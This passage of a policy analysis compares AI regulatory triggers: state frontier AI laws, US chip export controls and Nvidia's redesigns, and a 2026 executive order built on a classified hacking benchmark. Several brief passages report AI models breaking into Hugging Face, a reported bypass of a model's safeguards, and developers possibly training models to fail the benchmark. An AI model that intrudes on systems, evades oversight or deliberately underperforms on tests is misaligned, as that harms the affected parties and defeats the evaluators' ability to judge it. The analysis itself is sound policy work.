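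| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of funds | No appropriation in the law | Large developers | Large developers |

California and Illinois chose agencies that prepare for disasters. New York chose its bank and insurance regulator, which already supervises companies continuously.

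The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a provider is at least €15 million. A state could sue over several violations at once, but publicity and the risk of a wider investigation probably matter more to these companies than a single fine.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company, its main owners and three contacts. Companies must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The penalty for failing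 to file is $1,000 a day in New York, and it is the same in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315, the version before enactment.

A developer that failed to file for a full year would owe only $365,000 plus the unpaid fees, but the list may be more useful than the fine. A journalist or competitor can see that a well-known developer is missing from it and ask why, so the "null compliance" seen under New York City's automated hiring law is less likely. California has no such list, and the smaller frontier developers do not have to register anywhere.

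This part of the New York law contains a drafting error. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the law defines only "large frontier developer" and "frontier model." The engrossed Illinois text also uses "large frontier model." A court would probably work out what the legislatures meant, but a company could cite the undefined term to contest a penalty.

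None of the statutes sets a staff number or a budget. SB 53 contains no appropriation, according to the legislative counsel's digest, so California's agencies must do the work with existing money or obtain more through the state budget. New York and Illinois charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law. If an office cost $6 million a year (an invented figure) and eight developers split the cost equally, each would pay $750,000. If two of them failed to register, the other six would each pay $1 million, so they have a reason to report unregistered developers to the office.

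Some expertise is moving into government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives detailed advice on implementing SB 53, and Michael Chen, who helped write it, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Even one specialist is a noticeable addition for an office with perhaps ten companies to follow.

### Checking companies against their own promises

The duties require much less of the state than a license would. The developer decides which dangers to test for, which results would worry it and what it will do about them. The state has to check whether the developer published its framework, made true statements and did what it promised.

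Publication is the easiest requirement to check because an official can compare the framework on a company's website with the statute's ten topics without knowing how to build a model. If there are five to ten large developers, the office will receive five to ten frameworks and 20 to 40 quarterly summaries a year, which is a manageable volume.

Truthfulness and adherence are harder to check because the evidence is inside the company. Several provisions help the state obtain it. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents from legal retaliation when they report violations to the attorney general, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. California's protections cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation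 models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations, while Illinois's cover only dangers from frontier models.

This approach gives companies a reason to promise little, since a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to delay a release if a model passes a certain test. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, but California and Illinois omit the words "in detail". In all three states, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons, though publishing them may embarrass it.

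Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to it. More broadly, the Reason Foundation argues that the summaries will improve officials' understanding only if technical staff analyze them.

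AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's case for requiring plans when an agency can neither measure results nor prescribe methods. Ziosi and colleagues describe producing evidence for later laws as another purpose. Officials learn something about how a company works even from a mediocre framework, but a law meant to gather evidence gives less protection in the meantime.

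Enforcement has barely begun. New York and Illinois cannot act until their laws take effect, and California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53. The clearest sign of activity is in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

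Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called this a mistake. The duty to follow a published framework might still apply. OpenAI's framework has to address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If the investigation showed that OpenAI had broken a commitment in its framework, Bonta could seek a fine even if the company had no duty to report the incident.

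California may soon require more than adherence to companies' own plans. By mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). In November, he announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Officials will need more expertise to judge companies against a common standard than to compare a company's conduct with its own plan.

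### Who is left out

The most obvious gap is a capable developer with little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has sales of $40 million. It is a frontier developer, but it needs no framework, sends no quarterly summaries and faces no fine from the attorney general. The revenue condition is supposed to protect small businesses, but this company could afford to write a safety plan, since by Heim and Koessler's estimate it spent about $140 million on computing for a single model.

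The rules don't cover companies below the compute threshold at all, however high their revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below 10^26. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and to attempts to bypass their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

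A covered developer needs a framework and transparency reports only for its frontier models, so a small model that imitates a larger one may need neither. The revenue condition determines which companies have the heavier duties, but most of those duties still depend on the compute used for a particular model.

A law that applies only to companies above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold covers fewer companies unnecessarily but misses more that it should cover. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a small office while the law mainly gathers information, because the companies with the largest training runs usually also have large revenues. It would be much less reasonable if a state used the same trigger to decide who must protect a dangerous model against theft. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in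 the future and that it may then need to pass another law.

### Yearly advice without power to change the numbers

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess each year whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer are still suitable. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law covers them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These factors are close to the criteria in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues.

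Revenue does well by those criteria. A company knows its previous year's revenue before it starts training, and outsiders can look it up if the company publishes accounts. Outsiders often cannot verify compute, so the department might recommend better ways of checking it or a different metric. SB 53 allows either recommendation, which makes its review broader than the one in SB 1047.

However, the department can only recommend changes to the definitions. The legislature has to make them, and the Reason Foundation doubts that the department will always be able to persuade it. New York's office and the Illinois agency will also recommend updates in annual reports, starting in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. If only California acted on its advice, the three states would no longer share a trigger, and a company could be a large frontier developer in Illinois but not in California.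 SB 53 directs the department to align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, which would help if Congress adopted one.

### The case for regulating companies

Two months before SB 53 passed, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that facts about companies, rather than about models or uses, should trigger frontier AI laws. Dean Ball had criticized compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional and has since joined OpenAI. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. The paper's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

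Compute is hard to count. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from using more compute when answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor that stays below the threshold, lawmakers will have to decide whether the successor should be covered too.

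They also argue that much of the danger comes from the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to screen a new employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent such failures. Several models can also be riskier together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one model that acts skillfully on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. A rule based on each model's separate abilities could miss what the two can do together.

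US financial law often regulates companies rather than individual products, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. Drug law focuses on the products themselves, which change little once a manufacturer ships them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is much more like finance.

A company trigger would also save the regulator from deciding what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of their systems, and file separate reports before any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

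They also discuss mixed designs, such as a company-wide rule for any developer with at least one model above 10^26, possibly with a spending condition. They consider such a law a sensible intermediate step. The state laws are close to this design but use revenue instead of spending.

### Does spending work better as a trigger?

Rules based on spending cover different companies from rules based on revenue. The developers and figures in the table below are invented, and the last two columns compare the state laws with Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause.

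| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | State laws | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $6 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $1.5 billion | Basic duties, no fine | Covered |
| Large company with many small models | 6 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
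| Profitable company with one large model | 1.5 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $400 million | All duties | Not covered |
| Efficient laboratory | 4 × 10^25 | $300 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending trigger also covers well-funded companies with few sales and developers that rely on many small models, but neither trigger covers efficient laboratories.

Supporters of company triggers can point out that auditors already check large companies' accounts and that a company's finances change more slowly than its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators without technical training to find financial changes easier to follow. This is a strong argument for revenue but a weaker one for their own clause, because ordinary accounts have no line for "covered artificial intelligence research and development." The clause defines this work partly by whether it aims at reasoning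 comparable to a typical human's, so an accountant would have to decide which salaries, data purchases and chips counted.

Suppose a company buys $1.2 billion worth of chips and expects to use them for four years. It passes the $1 billion threshold if it counts the whole purchase at once, but it records only $300 million a year if it spreads the cost evenly, and less if some of the chips are used to serve customers. A legislature could specify the method, but it would then have to settle accounting questions much like the compute questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. These questions matter less if frontier developers spend many times the threshold.

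A developer might also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with such maneuvers. Courts can sometimes look through a company to its owners or treat related companies as one, and banking regulators test for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any attempt at evasion to be obvious because they count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

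Their answer is convincing for well-known companies, but a statute should still include affiliates explicitly, which their sample clause does not. The state laws include affiliates only when counting revenue. Read literally, the laws might not cover two sister companies if one trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and the other continued the training with 5 × 10^25, even though the model would have used 1.3 × 10^26 in total. A judge might reject this attempt to avoid the law, but adding affiliates to the compute definition would prevent the dispute.

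The most serious weakness of a spending trigger is that spending is a less direct measure of danger than capability. A company can waste $1 billion on a poor model, while a competitor with better methods builds a dangerous one for much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would discourage developers from looking for them, since finding one would bring the company under the law. Such capabilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A spending trigger applies before anyone knows what a model can do, and the law can then require the company to find out.

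This argument is persuasive for disclosure and testing, which are useful even if a company has nothing dangerous. It is less persuasive for costly restrictions, because a company's budget is weak evidence that they are needed.

It also doesn't address dangerous capabilities spreading to companies far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. If the number of such companies were manageable, a legislature could write another company-based law for them. Otherwise it might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a serious threat to personal liberty and possibly ineffective without international cooperation. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse. Even then, they argue, the leading developers would need separate supervision because the newest risks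 would probably still appear among them first.

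## US export controls on AI chips: a numerical limit that a seller designed around

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that reached two numerical limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded a month later with a product for Chinese customers that stayed under one of the limits and was otherwise almost unchanged. The government took about a year to replace the rule. Nobody has documented a developer similarly training a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold.

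### Two conditions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send certain advanced chips to China, to slow the Chinese military's use of AI and supercomputers. Officials would review most applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement came close to a ban.

A chip needed a license only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. The bureau calculated processing performance by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

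The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Chips made for video games also do a lot of arithmetic but rarely need to exchange data that fast, so the data-rate condition probably helped keep them outside the rule.

Officials could check this trigger with very little effort, because the bureau used the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, and nobody had to test a chip. The figures were also fairly trustworthy, because a company that understated a chip's speed to avoid the rule would also be understating it to its customers.

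Nvidia's A100 chip had a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second. On November 8, Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters report that at least two major Chinese server makers were offering the A800, a version with a data rate of 400. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* cites reports that the A800's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly the same. Nvidia also modified its newer H100 for China and sold it as the H800.

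| Chip | Processing performance | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | License needed under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | about the same as the A100 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | over 600 | Yes |
| H800 | about the same as the H100 | under 600 | No |

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it." The second phrase follows the wording of the rule, which also covered chips that a user could program to reach the listed data rate.

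The spokesperson added that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if this meant Nvidia's fiscal quarter, which ended on October 30, production began no more than 23 days after the bureau's announcement. Nvidia had some warning. Fortune (2023) reports that in August 2022 the company disclosed that the restrictions put $400 million in expected quarterly sales at risk. Nvidia also only had to slow the connections on an existing chip, which takes far less time than designing a new one.

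Nvidia could instead have exempted the A100 from the rule by cutting its processing speed by 4 percent, but the H100 would have needed a 70 percent cut. Lowering the data rate worked for both chips, and it slows training much less than an equal cut in processing speed. As an invented example, suppose a training run on A100s takes 100 days, with 85 spent computing and 15 waiting for data. At two thirds of the data rate, the waiting takes 22.5 days and the whole run takes 107.5. At two thirds of the processing speed, the computing takes 127.5 days and the whole run takes 142.5. Engineers can often reduce the waiting further by dividing the work so that the chips exchange less data.

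A company can avoid any trigger that requires two conditions by changing only one of them, and it will choose the one its customers value least.

### Replacing the data-rate test

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside its controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered any data center chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, however slowly it exchanged data. The A800 and H800 therefore needed licenses. In one reply to public comments, the bureau said it had kept the data-rate test, but the new thresholds contain no such test, and the National Law Review also reports its removal.

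Without another condition, buyers could have replaced each restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips that score 1,600 can do as much arithmetic as one that scores 4,800. The bureau therefore added a condition based on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Rule for data center chips going to China |
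|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the bureau and wait 25 days for its answer |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the bureau and wait 25 days for its answer |

A chip that scores 1,600 needs a license if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. To avoid the notification requirement as well, the manufacturer would have to spread the same processing power over more than 500 square millimeters. This is possible, but silicon is expensive, so the buyer would pay more for a larger chip that does no more work.

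The lighter notification requirement suits the less powerful chips, since the bureau was less certain that they were dangerous. The bureau also needed a new way to spare consumer products once the data-rate test was gone, so it exempted chips scoring below 4,800 if the seller neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. Sellers can easily change how they market a chip, so this exemption leaves some room for gaming, but only for chips below the main threshold.

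The new rule was also easier to apply. Companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation." The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced the old technical notes with a clearer method. Commerce dealt with a similar problem the following year when it proposed how AI developers should count training compute.

Nvidia redesigned its product again, but this time the second trigger forced it to give up much more of the capability that the government wanted to restrict. Its new chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 line and about 15 percent of the H100's score. The H20 kept very fast memory, which neither rule limited and which is valuable for running a finished model.

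The new thresholds took effect on November 17, 2023, more than 13 months after the bureau announced the first rule. Nvidia had taken only weeks to make the change they addressed. The bureau was still quick for a regulator, but it also had unusual freedom to act. It issued both versions as interim final rules, which let it impose the controls before considering comments, and it could replace the metric itself, which California's Department of Technology cannot do.

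### The rules in late 2026

By 2026 the government was willing to let China buy much more powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, kept the license requirement but had officials review applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming denial. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limits as a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and names Nvidia's H200 as a chip that qualifies. The processing limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which a chip needs a license.

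Checking the conditions for such a license takes more work than looking up a chip's specifications. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. An official can use sales records to check whether shipments stay within the volume limit, but has to judge whether the screening is rigorous.

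Remote access had been a known gap for years. A company in China could rent computing power from a data center in another country without importing any controlled chips. A commenter raised this after the 2022 rule, and the bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

BIS issued a rule in November 2026. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million in total processing performance to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

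An exporter can look up a chip's speed, but it has to ask a data center who its future customers will be. The data center may not know that, or who ultimately owns those customers. If officials count the total separately for each data center, a customer could also divide its work among several of them.

The same rule requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there could end up in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts qualifying customers with US headquarters, but exporters must report those transactions. Adding whole countries is simple to administer because destinations are easy to identify, but it also covers many buyers with no connection to China.

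### Redesign and diversion

The A800 was a redesign that complied with the rule as written, and Nvidia sold it openly and published its specifications. In diversion, which is illegal, someone obtains a restricted chip and sends it to a customer who could not have bought it legally. The government can reduce redesign by choosing a better trigger, as it did in 2023, but no threshold stops diversion, because the people involved already know that the rule covers the chip.

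Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, mentioned smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access together when he opened a hearing on December 3, 2026, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). But until two weeks before the hearing, US export controls generally did not prevent a data center abroad from renting computing power to a Chinese company. Renting was closer to redesigning a chip than to smuggling one, because it relied on a gap in the rule. The November rule addresses this gap, though enforcing it will require much more investigation than comparing a chip with a threshold.

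At the hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were reaching China this way. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). His acknowledgment makes it hard to dispute that diversion happens, but it does not show how many chips are involved.

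In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. Customers could still have misled the company. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling," and that Nvidia had developed technology to help detect it. Nvidia has an interest in sharing responsibility with the government, but he is probably right that a manufacturer cannot follow every chip through a chain of resellers.

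The government has limited means of doing so itself. Classifying chips takes little work because one product sheet covers every unit of a model. If a manufacturer sold a million chips of ten different models, the bureau would need to read only ten product sheets, but someone could divert any of the million chips. To police diversion, the bureau would need investigators, cooperation from other governments and information from sellers, and the work would grow with the number of customers and resellers.

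Evidence on the bureau's resources is mixed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes the bureau among the trade agencies that would receive "targeted investments." Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes objections from both parties to proposed budget cuts at the bureau.

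The bureau has shifted its emphasis toward punishment. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also describes a bureau that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Larger penalties can deter violations without many more staff if the bureau catches enough violators. But reducing outreach takes more resources than it saves if it leads honest companies to misclassify their products. After the 2022 rule, commenters warned that smaller companies might not understand whether it covered them.

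### What carries over to training compute

Nvidia's response is strong evidence of how companies react when a threshold cuts them off from a valuable market, but weaker evidence of how they react to reporting requirements, which leave a developer free to sell its model.

Training compute is more like a chip's processing performance than its data rate, because cutting training compute usually weakens the model. But developers can recover some of the loss through distillation or by using more compute when the model answers. Before adopting a threshold, lawmakers could ask engineers to find the easiest way to keep a capable model under it, as Nvidia's engineers must have done with the A100.

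The state AI laws combine two conditions, as the 2022 chip rule did, but few companies would give up revenue to avoid writing a safety framework. Combining conditions is therefore less risky when each one measures something the company wants more of.

Training compute is harder for regulators to check than chip speed. Chip makers publish speeds because customers want to know them, while AI developers often keep training compute secret. If a developer exceeds a compute threshold and doesn't disclose it, the problem resembles chip diversion, and better rules for counting compute would not solve it.

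## The June 2026 US executive order: coverage decided by a classified capability test

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells US security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to use the results to decide which models the government would like to see before release. The test alone determines which models are covered, and the order does not mention training compute or revenue. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, but the EU mostly uses a compute figure to sort models.

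### What prompted the order

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that can both find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model alarmed the intelligence community and the cybersecurity industry, and NOTUS reports that the administration's tone on AI safety changed as a result.

In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order, then abruptly postponed the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed in June. The final order asks developers for access up to 30 days before release, down from up to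 90 days in an early version.

### From benchmark to designation

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The order gives no other definition of that term, so coverage depends on a model's cyber capabilities, regardless of its size.

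| Body | Part in the process |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Builds the benchmark and the access framework with the next two agencies; its director sets the threshold |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helps build both; its director advises on the threshold |
| Treasury Department | Helps build both; also leads a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws |
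| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the benchmark, the framework and the threshold |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce | Advises on the benchmark and the framework |

The order says the NSA director makes "such a determination," which grammatically refers to choosing the threshold. The order doesn't say who applies the threshold to a particular model, though the NSA is the obvious candidate.

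Under the access framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access and help it choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will also get the model early. Early access is meant to let banks, hospitals and utilities repair their systems before attackers can use an equally capable model. The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although short accounts of the order usually say it ends at public release. The government may therefore have a model well over a month before the public does.

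All of this is voluntary. The order contains no penalties and says that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert, concluded that developers keep control over when they release a model. The administration probably had little choice. As Just Security points out, a compulsory permit scheme would have needed authority from an existing or new statute, and the order cites none.

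### Interventions before the test was due

On June 12, before the benchmark was ready, Anthropic announced that it had received a US export control directive to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

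The officials were concerned because Amazon researchers had reported bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and getting it to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic disputed the report's significance, arguing that the bypass did not give general users the more sensitive cyber capabilities it reserved for Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). It also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The directive ended on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then, MeriTalk reports, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government.

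A capability threshold would not have settled this dispute, because both sides knew that the underlying model was good at finding flaws and disagreed about how well the safeguards kept that ability from the public. The order does not say whether testers should measure a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with safeguards off shows what capabilities a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get, and the designation then doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards. The EU similarly does not count safeguards as evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities.

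Next, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners. The consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default." On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch. The agencies then still had more than three weeks to finish the benchmark, so neither intervention shows how the designation process works.

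Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary program was in effect a licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects mainly to a president exercising this power in secret and without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the program a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval.

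*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the broader claim that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The two best-documented cases support only part of this. In one, the government forced a company to withdraw models already available, and in the other it delayed a general release by 12 days. Two cases are weak evidence for "regularly," although companies may have held back other models without announcing it. The complaint about unspecified criteria is much better supported, because the government published no standard that either company could have checked its models against.

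The disagreement over licensing matters for the trigger because a heavier duty makes a wrong classification more harmful. A company can tolerate a secret test that leads to an invitation to cooperate, but it has far more reason to demand the criteria and a chance to contest the result if failing to cooperate could keep its product off the market. ARI would let the government halt a dangerous release by emergency order, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, whereas the June directive lasted 18 days.

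### A framework that companies could not copy

The agencies finished the framework on time, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with selected companies on August 4. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even these companies had to rely on memory. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

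There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Published hacking tasks could help attackers, and could also help developers game the test. Developers usually want a high benchmark score, but here a low score keeps the model out of the program. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving its general hacking skill almost intact, which it can't do precisely without having seen the tasks.

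The case for withholding everything else is weaker. A fixed pass mark is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but companies can't plan around a rule they haven't read. By Diver's criteria, it is neither transparent nor accessible. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." That may be enough for three or four laboratories whose staff talk to officials every week, but it is of little use to a company deciding for the first time whether to come forward.

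Before the August meeting, Semafor warned that companies left out of the briefings could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller laboratories objected to the private rulebook, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. These developers arguably need the information most, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

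The agencies could reduce these problems without revealing the live tasks by publishing the types of task, a description of the pass mark (for example, the ability to break into a typical company network without help) and a few retired examples. They could also give each developer its own results with an explanation. The order already lets them share assessments with developers "as appropriate," but a company cannot force them to, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

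In September the White House added an agreement with a much simpler trigger: it covers only the companies that signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business promised internal controls and outside audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them, which comes close to admitting that the government lacked the capacity to inspect them.

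In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anyone can check whether a company has signed, but a company that poses a risk can decline to sign. Microsoft, which agreed to government testing in May, is not among the six.

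### What a capability test involves

To test hacking ability, testers usually set up an isolated network of computers with known weaknesses, hide a short string of text on one of them, and give the model the tools a human hacker would use. If the model returns the string, it has broken in. Software can score this, which makes hacking one of the easier dangerous capabilities to measure. Nobody can safely or legally test as directly whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

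The test result tracks the danger much more closely than compute does. It reflects gains from better algorithms, distillation and training after the main run, which a compute total can miss. It also reflects much of the gain from longer reasoning, provided the testers let the model reason for as long as an attacker would.

A low score is harder to interpret because testers may see no successes from a model that succeeds at a difficult attack only occasionally. The table shows the chance that they will see at least one, if attempts are independent.

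| Attempts by the testers | Model that succeeds 5% of the time | Model that succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 95% |

A team that stopped after ten attempts would probably report that neither model could carry out the attack. A criminal who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 50 successes with the first model and ten with the second. Testers can run many attempts at once, so 30 days may be long enough, but each attempt uses computing time. When a model fails, specialists have to work out whether it lacked the skill or had poor instructions or an unsuitable tool.

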